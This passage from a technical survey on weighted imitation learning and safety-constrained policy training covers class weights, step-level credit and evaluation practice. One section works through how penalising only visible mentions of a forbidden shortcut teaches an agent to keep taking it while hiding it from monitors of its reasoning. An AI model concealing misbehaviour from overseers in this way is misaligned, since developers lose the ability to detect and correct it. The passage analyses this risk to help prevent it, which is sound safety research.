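Burnwal and colleagues tested the method on six DSRL tasks. In the table, cost means the policy's cost per episode minus that of a policy trained with access to the true rewards and costs. A value of zero therefore means the two policies are equally safe, and the figures aren't comparable with the normalised costs in earlier tables.

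| Task | Cloning all unlabelled runs | Best of three earlier methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks and kept nearly all of the reward on the speed tasks. An earlier method was much safer on PointCircle2, and SafeMIL was no better than plain cloning on PointButton1. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but this figure means little because they subtracted another policy's cost from each method's cost before dividing. If that policy's cost on Walker2d were 20, for example, SafeMIL's total cost would be about 21 and the best alternative's about 27.

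The data was also easier than most real data, because the unlabelled runs came only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of each dataset. On Walker2d, the safe runs had an average cost of 12 and the non-preferred runs had an average cost of 325.

### Weighting steps or whole trajectories

SafeMIL estimates a cost for every step, so it could also weight each step separately. Burnwal and colleagues tried this, weighting each step by 1 − c(s,a). Step weights did slightly better than trajectory weights on Swimmer and slightly worse on PointGoal1.

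Weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories made little difference, possibly because the weights were never negative. When a harmless step in a risky run loses some weight, the policy can still learn that step from the safe runs, so only a little data is lost. Negative weights would push the policy away from the step, and the choice between step and trajectory weights could then matter much more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of weighting single steps, because one scheme used a linear formula and the other an exponential one.

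*OSIL*, a later method by the same researchers, uses step costs to discourage risky actions directly. It learns a step-level cost model from similar data, then uses it to train a second model that estimates the total future cost of an action. The policy learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, with a penalty for the estimated future cost of the action it would choose. The penalty grows when the estimated cost of the policy's choices is higher than that of the recorded actions. Across its tasks, the method was nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best alternative.

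A penalty on the policy's own choices also covers actions missing from the logs, which a negative weight on a recording cannot do. But the cost estimates for those actions are based on little or no data. OSIL also trains its cost model to represent nearby steps in a run similarly. This helps when danger builds up gradually, but it probably assigns some of the cost of a sudden mistake to the steps around it.

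### Useful steps in failed responses

Long responses from language models often mix right and wrong steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model adding up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds 14 of them, from 105 to 196, but adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, and so gets a total of 2,093. It then adds the numbers one by one and gets the correct total of 2,107, but still answers 2,093. An equal penalty on every token makes the correct check less likely as well as the addition error.

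Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 responses with wrong final answers. It solved 41.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for the standard instruction-tuned model and 52.8% for a model trained on 19,000 correct responses to the same training problems. The responses came from a dataset built with DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so the trained model may have improved mainly because it learned to reason at length.

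They then trained on a fixed dataset of about 66,000 responses, 14,896 of them wrong. A program split the wrong responses into steps, and two other models judged each step. If both judged a step correct, its negative weight was multiplied by a factor β. At β = 1 these steps get the same full penalty as the rest, at 0 training ignores them, and below 0 it rewards them. The table shows the average score over three maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

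| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.09 |
| Correct responses only | 64.64 |
| TOPR | 67.11 |
| Full penalty on all steps | 67.44 |
| Half penalty on correct steps (β = 0.5) | 68.45 |

Halving the penalty on correct steps added one point. It added 2.4 points on AIME 2025 but lowered the score by 0.6 on MATH problems. Most of the β values tested, including −0.5, beat the full penalty.

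However, the gain may not come from identifying the correct steps. Of the 118 million tokens in wrong responses, one judge labeled 65 million as belonging to correct steps and the other labeled 38 million, and they agreed on only 26 million. Yet softening the penalty with any of the three sets of labels beat applying it in full on AIME, and the three averages were within 0.6 points of one another. Softening also lowers the total negative weight, which can help on its own. Halving the penalty on 26 million tokens reduces the negative-to-positive ratio ρ from 1 to roughly 0.89. Softening the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much the judging contributes.

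### Weighting tokens by their effect on the answer

In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) change where the penalty falls while keeping its total about the same. They train on fresh responses rather than recorded ones. For each token, they measure how sensitive the probability of the response's final answer is to small changes in the token's input. They convert the logarithm of this sensitivity to a weight between 0.5 and 5 that averages about 1 over the response. The weight multiplies the advantage that GRPO would otherwise apply equally to all tokens.

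Pala and colleagues compared three versions, which apply the weights to correct responses, wrong responses or both. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of maths problems.

| Responses with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Correct only | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Wrong only | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| All | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Weighting tokens only in wrong responses gave the best peak accuracy on both models. On the smaller model, weighting all responses did nearly as well, but on the larger one it gained only about a point over GRPO. Weighting only wrong responses gained 4.3 points on the larger model, much of it from AIME 2024, where the model got 43 correct answers instead of 33 on 30 problems with three attempts at each.

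Tokens in the middle of a response got higher weights on average when the response was wrong. Pala and colleagues suggest that these higher weights gather around the errors. That would explain the result, but the weights measure how much a token influences the answer, not whether the token is correct. In the multiples-of-7 example, the final answer of 2,093 depends on the correct count of 14 as well as the wrong sum of 299, so both could get high weights.

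### Penalising a mark and keeping the behaviour

Credit assignment can also fail when training penalises a visible sign of bad behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. The covariance rule for weighted cloning, which *HarnessMDP* proves, helps to explain this. If Ψ is any feature of a trajectory, such as whether the driver used the left lane, the weights w change its average by

ΔΨ = Cov(w, Ψ) / mean(w).

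The formula follows from subtracting the old average from the new one, which is mean(wΨ)/mean(w). In the ten-step drive, suppose the good drives have weight 1 and the bad ones 0. The mean weight is then 0.6, and the covariance with the left lane is 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.14. Use of the left lane falls by 0.14/0.6, or 23 points, from 40% to 17%, although the lane had nothing to do with the labels.

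The formula describes the reweighted recordings, which a trained policy may not match exactly. HarnessMDP trained a controller to choose operations for a language-model agent, such as retrieving information, checking a result or submitting an answer. Each run's training weight depended only on how well it did compared with other runs of the same task. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. But on research tasks, the rate of premature submissions rose by 25 percentage points, while accuracy stayed about the same.

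In the coding tasks, the learned controller checked more often and raised accuracy by 10 points, but forcing a check before every submission had no effect. The paper concludes that it matters when the agent checks. Checking may also have been partly a sign that a run was going well for other reasons.

The same arithmetic can penalise the visible sign of a bad behaviour while reinforcing the behaviour itself. Suppose that an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 30 of 100 runs and says so in its notes in 20 of them. A reviewer who reads the notes marks only those 20 runs as undesirable. If undesirable runs have weight −0.25 and all others have weight 1, the shortcut has a net weight of 10 × 1 − 20 × 0.25 = +5, because the reviewer passed the ten runs in which the agent didn't mention it. Mentioning the shortcut has a net weight of −5, because it appears only in the marked runs. The policy learns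 to stop mentioning the shortcut, but training still reinforces taking it.

Removing the marked runs has a similar effect. Of the 80 that remain, 10 contain an unmentioned shortcut, so the share of runs with an unmentioned shortcut rises from 10% to 12.5%. If those 10 runs have a weight of 2 because the shortcut earns higher scores, the share rises to 22%. Total use of the shortcut has fallen from 30%, but a reviewer who still reads only the notes would find no shortcuts.

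Developers who monitor a language model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour face the same risk. If training penalised whatever a monitor flagged, the model could learn to keep misbehaving but leave the misbehaviour out of its reasoning. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, to preserve its ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

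## Choosing the weights and testing the result

After choosing labels and a loss, a developer still has to set the weights. The good and bad classes are rarely the same size, so the developer usually starts by deciding how much extra weight to give the smaller one to offset its size.

### Correcting for class sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's class weights so that

1 ≤ λ_d n_d / (λ_u n_u) ≤ 1.5,

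where n_d and n_u are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The desirable class then has at least as much total weight as the undesirable class, and at most one and a half times as much. The range comes from experiments. On imbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, a ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever class was smaller. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated ratings, 1:1 worked best.

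TraC uses the same ratio under the name η but sets it to 0.25 or 0.5. The table shows what the two rules give for 2,000 desirable and 8,000 undesirable trajectories. It includes both readings of η because TraC's formula and the accompanying explanation imply opposite directions.

| Rule | λ_d/λ_u | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, ratio of 1 | 4 | 20% |
| KTO, ratio of 1.5 | 6 | 14% |
| TraC, η = 0.25 as printed | 1 | 50% |
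| TraC, η = 0.25 inverted | 16 | 6% |

The last column works like the baseline V for signed weights. At the start of training, both KTO's loss and the logistic loss push a behaviour up only if its share of desirable recordings is above λ_u/(λ_d + λ_u). Competition from other behaviours can still make that behaviour less likely.

With a ratio of 1, the threshold equals the share of desirable recordings in the whole dataset, so training compares each behaviour with the dataset's average. If few recordings are desirable, the threshold is low. In this dataset, KTO's rule would initially reinforce a manoeuvre that went wrong three times out of four, while TraC's formula as printed would suppress it.

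Ethayarajh and colleagues explain their rule by saying that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that λ_d n_d < λ_u n_u may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity, but they report no experiment on this. The closest evidence comes from TraC, whose printed settings follow the suggestion, but it is weak because the direction of η is uncertain and the cost hardly changed when η did.

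Better evidence that weights can compensate for a shortage of good examples comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who started with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples and threw away 90% of the desirable ones. They then set λ_u = 1 and λ_d = 13.33, which restores the 4:3 ratio. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full dataset. But outperforming DPO is a low standard here, since the study found that such training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. A weight of 13.33 also multiplies the effect of every bad response mislabelled as good.

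### Two sweeps

The next table shows how the results changed when Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_d and kept λ_u at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over split pairs from UltraFeedback. Splitting the pairs made the classes equal in size, so λ_d is also the ratio of their total weights. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

| λ_d | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
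|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score fell seven points with a ratio of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, but only two with 0.75, which is outside it. These results favor a ratio near 1 over a higher one. The best value also depends on the loss. For a version of KTO without a reference policy, Ethayarajh and colleagues settled on λ_d = 1.75, and changing it to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard by several points.

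A much heavier penalty can work when the policy keeps producing fresh responses. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical questions in Chinese. Such answers are not simply right or wrong, so they had the model write four per question and treated those scoring at or above the group's average as positive and the rest as negative. They held the weight on one class at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5.

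With a negative weight of 5, training reached the highest reward but fluctuated a lot in its later stages. With a positive weight of 5, the entropy of the model's outputs collapsed almost completely and its answers became very short. The table shows the trained models' scores on two sets of questions. The first number in each cell measures how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with that of a reference answer, and the second measures their relevance to that reference answer.

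| Positive weight | Negative weight | RJUA (urology) | CMD (general medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.293 / 0.940 | 0.147 / 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.232 / 0.922 | 0.158 / 0.724 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 / 0.970 | 0.184 / 0.787 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 / 0.976 | 0.187 / 0.793 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 / 0.983 | 0.186 / 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 / 0.958 | 0.185 / 0.808 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 / 0.903 | 0.194 / 0.778 |
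| 0 | 1 | 0.327 / 0.971 | 0.194 / 0.792 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best ratio of positive to negative weight is about 1:5. The two settings with that ratio came first and second on the urology questions but not on the general questions, where training on the negative answers alone did about as well. Chance probably also has a large effect on the scores. On the urology questions, adding a positive weight of 0.05 to purely negative training lowered the overlap score from 0.327 to 0.263, but raising that weight to 0.1 brought it back to 0.322.

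The choice of measure matters more than the exact ratio. Zeng and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, whose scoring guide gives most weight to medical accuracy, completeness and clinical safety. On this measure, training on good answers alone scored higher than training on bad answers alone, with 0.738 against 0.702 on the urology questions and 0.783 against 0.544 on the general ones. The tables for the sweep don't include the judge's scores. A developer who wanted accurate and safe medical advice might therefore have picked quite different weights from the same runs.

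The 1:5 ratio is also unsuitable for a fixed dataset, because it sets the negative-to-positive ratio ρ to about 5, and untapered training on such data has no stable equilibrium at that value.

### Weights that adapt during training

Zeng and colleagues argue that no fixed ratio suits the whole of training, because a policy that is becoming too uniform needs a different balance from one that is becoming too random. Their method, Entropy-driven Adaptive Policy Optimization (EAPO), keeps the negative weight fixed and sets the positive weight at step t to

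w⁺ = w₀ · H_t / H₀,

where H_t is the current entropy of the policy's outputs, H₀ is the entropy at the start, and w₀ is 0.2. The weight cannot go above 2. If the entropy halves, the positive weight falls to 0.1, so penalties count for relatively more and push the entropy back up. If the entropy doubles, the positive weight rises to 0.4.

EAPO's rule kept the entropy stable, whereas entropy exploded with a fixed positive weight of 0.2. But EAPO scored slightly lower on the urology questions, with 0.330 for overlap and 0.973 for relevance, compared with 0.337 and 0.983 for the fixed weight. On an average that also includes the best of eight attempts, EAPO scored 0.664, almost the same as the 0.662 for training on negative answers alone.

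*Don't Let Gains FADE* describes a similar rule that adjusts the negative weight instead. It divides the weight of each failed response by

δ = 1 + H − H*,

limited to the range from 0.3 to 1, where H is a moving average of the entropy and H* is a target of about half the initial entropy. If the target is 1.0 and the entropy drops to 0.6, δ is 0.6 and failures count 1.67 times as much. A second rule gives extra weight to hard problems while the model still fails most of them. Together, the two rules brought a 7-billion-parameter model to its best accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weights. When the experimenters replaced both signals with a fixed timetable, the model's solutions became less varied.

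Constrained reinforcement learning has an older adaptive weight, the Lagrange multiplier. Call it ν. Training maximises the return minus ν times the cost, and after each round it updates the multiplier by

ν ← max(0, ν + ε(C̄ − κ)),

where C̄ is the policy's average cost, κ is the limit and ε is a small step size. With a limit of 40, an average cost of 60 and ε = 0.01, each round adds 0.2 to ν. Once the cost is below the limit, ν shrinks again.

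A rising multiplier ν can change the sign of a trajectory's weight, R − νC − V. Suppose a trajectory has return R = 30 and cost C = 50, and the baseline is V = 10. At ν = 0.2, the weight is 30 − 10 − 10 = +10, and training reinforces the trajectory. Two rounds later, ν is 0.6, the weight is 30 − 30 − 10 = −10, and training suppresses it.

Someone still has to set the target for an adaptive rule. In the FADE experiments, a target entropy of 1.3 brought back the problems of a fixed heavy penalty, while a target of 0.5 avoided them. The Lagrange multiplier has the advantage that its target is the safety limit itself, which people care about directly, unlike a particular level of entropy.

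But adjusting the multiplier requires the policy's cost, which a method that learns only from recordings has to estimate. If the estimate is too low, the multiplier stops rising while the policy is still unsafe. Gong and colleagues compared TraC with two offline methods that use a multiplier, and these often exceeded the cost limit or stayed within it while earning almost no reward. BCQ-Lag kept its average cost within the limit on only 8 of the 38 DSRL tasks. BEAR-Lag did so on 14, but nine of those were the MetaDrive tasks, where its average reward was 0.02. Errors in the cost estimates are a likely cause, although the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

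### Why a weight may have little effect

Even a large change in a weight sometimes makes hardly any difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the heavier class. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images the networks labelled as dogs.

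The reason is that the networks could classify every training image correctly. An example's margin m is the amount by which the network's score favours the right label. For large margins, the usual classification loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 2. But a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its margins, and at a margin of 100 a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

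Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored part of the effect of the weights, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Removing examples from one class changed the predictions where reweighting had failed to. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern for the L2 penalty and dropout on the same image dataset.

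Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the shape of the loss function. If the loss shrinks with the margin m like 1/m instead of e^(−m), a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes. With losses of this kind, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and weights. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when weights still have an effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models with too few parameters to fit all the data, and notes earlier findings that weights affect small networks more than large ones.

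These studies concern classifiers, so any conclusion about policies is an inference. Weights matter in the four-action example because the recordings contain different actions for the same situation, and the probabilities of those actions must sum to one. In real driving data, the exact same state almost never occurs twice, so a network large enough to memorise the data could reproduce the recorded action in every state, whatever the positive weights. With enough training, weighted cloning may therefore approach plain cloning.

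In the logistic loss, a trajectory's label sets the sign of its weight, which determines whether training pushes its score up or down. No amount of training makes these two directions equivalent, so a mislabelled trajectory can keep harming the policy long after the size of λ_d or λ_u has stopped mattering.

How much the effect fades depends on how long training lasts. BERT, an early language model, is normally fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data, but Byrd and Lipton had to train it for more than 100 before the differences between extreme weights settled. Most fine-tuning of language models therefore ends while the weights still affect the result, which fits the large differences in KTO's sweep after a single pass. Robot policies often train for much longer. TraC takes at least 100,000 steps with batches of 96, and a DSRL dataset has about 2,000 trajectories on average. If each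 batch contains 96 trajectories, training uses each one thousands of times, which may be another reason why changing η had so little effect.

Weights can also have little effect because the examples they favour are scarce. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) gave more weight to problems that the model usually failed. A problem with one success in 16 attempts counts about half as much as a problem with eight under GRPO, but nearly twice as much under one of their rules. A small model that initially solved 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles reached about 80% with this kind of weighting and 74% without it. The weighting made no notable difference for models that had already learned to reason from worked examples and started at 30% to 40% on other maths problems.

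On the puzzles, all the methods performed about equally for the first 150 to 200 steps, after which the new weights performed better. The effect of a weight can therefore appear late as well as fade, so a comparison at a single point in training can miss it.

### What to log during training

A falling loss is poor evidence that a policy is learning what its developer intends. In DPO, for example, the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. The developer can spot problems earlier by tracking a few other quantities, especially if they also compute them on recordings kept out of training.

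| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of desirable and undesirable examples | Both fall | The learning rate is too high, or probability is moving to behaviour outside the data |
| | Both rise | The policy is copying what the two classes have in common, and the penalty is too weak to separate them |
| | Undesirable examples keep falling at a steady rate | Nothing is tapering the penalty |
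| Distance from the reference policy | Grows faster and faster | The negative weights have overpowered the positive ones |
| | Stays near zero | The weights or the learning rate are too small to change the policy |
| Entropy | Falls quickly | Too much positive weight |
| | Keeps rising | Too much negative weight |

The first row needs some care because successful runs can show different patterns. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise that undesirable examples should become less likely relative to the reference, while desirable ones should stay level or become more likely. They add that desirable examples may stay level in a good run if the reference has already learned from similar data. Early in training, both kinds of example may harmlessly become more likely if the policy did not start as a clone and is still learning basic skills.

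KTO computes an estimate of the policy's distance from the reference, but that estimate is a poor way to detect when the policy has moved too far. To save time, KTO pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt, and it replaces any negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the resulting estimate can be too low. It is better to sample new responses from the policy periodically and measure their log ratios directly. For a robot that learns only from recordings, the developer can measure how far the policy's actions differ from the reference's in recorded states, but this leaves out unfamiliar states that the policy may reach.

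Entropy can also be misleading. *Don't Let Gains FADE* found no correlation between a policy's entropy and the share of problems it could solve in 100 attempts. Policies trained with heavy negative weights kept a high entropy but eventually solved fewer problems in 100 attempts. In a 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the change from training with these weights was in the output layer, compared with less than 10% under balanced weights, and most of that change lay along a single direction. A developer who cares about variety should therefore track the number of distinct good solutions as well as entropy.

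With a tapered loss, it also helps to log each class's total contribution to the update after the taper, since this can differ greatly from the nominal weights.

### Testing the trained policy

The tests of TraC are a reasonable minimum for offline safety work. Gong and colleagues trained policies for three cost limits with three random seeds each, and ran 20 episodes per evaluation. They also counted the tasks on which the average cost stayed within the limit. On MetaDrive, the policy cloned from safe runs had an average cost of 0.58 across tasks but 3.25 on the task with hard roads and sparse traffic, a failure that the mean alone would have hidden.

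Mean rewards can mislead in the same way. CDT's mean reward on MetaDrive was 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the safe clone. Much of CDT's reward came from two tasks on which it broke the cost limit, and its mean on the remaining tasks was 0.29. Rewards are easier to compare when the table also gives the mean over safe tasks only.

Twenty episodes are enough to estimate an average cost but not to rule out rare accidents. A policy that causes a serious accident in one in ten episodes has a 12% chance of completing 20 episodes without one. After n episodes without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is roughly 3/n. The exact bound after 20 such episodes is about 14%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free episodes.

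Testers also have to look for harmful behaviour that the data does not contain, because a test that counts only C will miss a policy that has switched to D. For a robot, the tester can measure how far the policy's actions are from the nearest recorded action in a similar state, then simulate the episodes with the largest distances. For a language model, someone has to read what the model now writes in place of the bad responses, as the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues showed. The count should also include garbled or invalid outputs.

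Narrow tests can miss the loss of useful behaviour. In KTO's sweep, reducing λ_d from 1 to 0.5 lowered the MMLU score by about one point and raised the HumanEval score, but it also lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed that loss. Tests that measure only safety would similarly miss the failures of a robot that avoids accidents by standing still and a language model that refuses harmless requests, because both get excellent safety scores.

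The choice of judge also matters. In a comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, people preferred KTO's responses to the reference responses 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, so the gap shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. People and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of individual responses. Anyone who uses an automated judge to choose the weights should have people check a sample of its decisions.

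### Choosing weights without live trials

The usual way to tune a weight is to train a policy with each candidate value, run them all and keep the best one. This defeats much of the purpose of an offline method, because the search produces plenty of bad policies that then have to be run. Testing four values of η with four values of the weight floor δ, using three seeds and 20 episodes for each combination, takes 960 live episodes, many of them with policies that would be unsafe on a road. Benchmark studies avoid the danger by running every candidate in a simulator, but their scores then depend on a tuning step that a real user might not be able to repeat.

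The best of 16 noisy scores also owes something to chance, so the final test should use new seeds and situations.

Offline estimates can replace some of these trials. The simplest one reweights the recorded costs by how much more or less likely the new policy makes each trajectory:

estimated cost = (1/n) Σ [π(τ_i)/μ(τ_i)] C(τ_i).

This works if the recordings cover everything that the policy does. The four-action example shows what can go wrong. Under a logistic loss with λ_d/λ_u = 1/4, the policy chose A 30% of the time, B 7.5%, C 1.5% and D 61%. Suppose every undesirable recording is a failure that costs 1. The failure rates in the data are then 25% for A, 50% for B and 83% for C, and the estimate for the new policy is

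0.30 × 0.25 + 0.075 × 0.50 + 0.015 × 0.83 ≈ 0.125.

D never appears in the recordings, so it adds nothing to this estimate. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 12.5%, if D is always safe, to 73.5%, if D always fails. Although the estimate is far below the 50% failure rate in the data, the true rate could be higher than 50%.

The ratios π/μ show the problem in this case. Their average over the data should be close to 1, but it is 0.39 because the recordings cover only 39% of what the policy does. This check is much less reliable for long trajectories, because the ratios multiply over the steps, as in TOPR, and a few trajectories with huge ratios can determine the estimate. The method also needs μ, as TOPR does.

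Another option is to train a model that predicts future costs, as OSIL does. This gives steadier estimates for long runs, but the estimates for actions that aren't in the logs are guesses. These guesses are least reliable for the weights that move the policy furthest from the data.

Offline estimates are therefore better for rejecting candidates than for approving them. A policy is probably not worth a trial if it looks unsafe where the data covers it well, or if it relies heavily on actions the data doesn't cover. The few candidates that remain can go to a simulator, and then to trials with a human ready to take over. Language models that only write text are easier to test, since a developer can generate responses and grade them without acting on them. An agent that can send messages or change files needs an isolated test environment.

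### A short procedure

1. Clone all the data, then clone only the desirable trajectories. Any method that uses the undesirable ones has to beat the second clone.
2. Compute the total weight of each class from the training code, including the effect of averaging, instead of trusting the name of a setting.
3. With a tapered or sigmoid loss, start with equal totals. With plain negative weights on a fixed dataset, start with ρ well below 1.
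4. Change one weight at a time, by factors of about two, with several seeds. Save the policy at several points in training, because the effect of a weight can fade or appear late.
5. Drop runs in which desirable examples become steadily less likely or the distance from the reference grows faster and faster.
6. Use offline estimates to reject candidates that look unsafe or that rely on actions outside the data.
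7. Test the remaining candidates on new seeds and situations, at every cost limit that matters. Record what replaces the bad behaviour and which useful behaviour has gone.
8. If the undesirable trajectories bring no clear improvement over the second clone, set their weight to zero.
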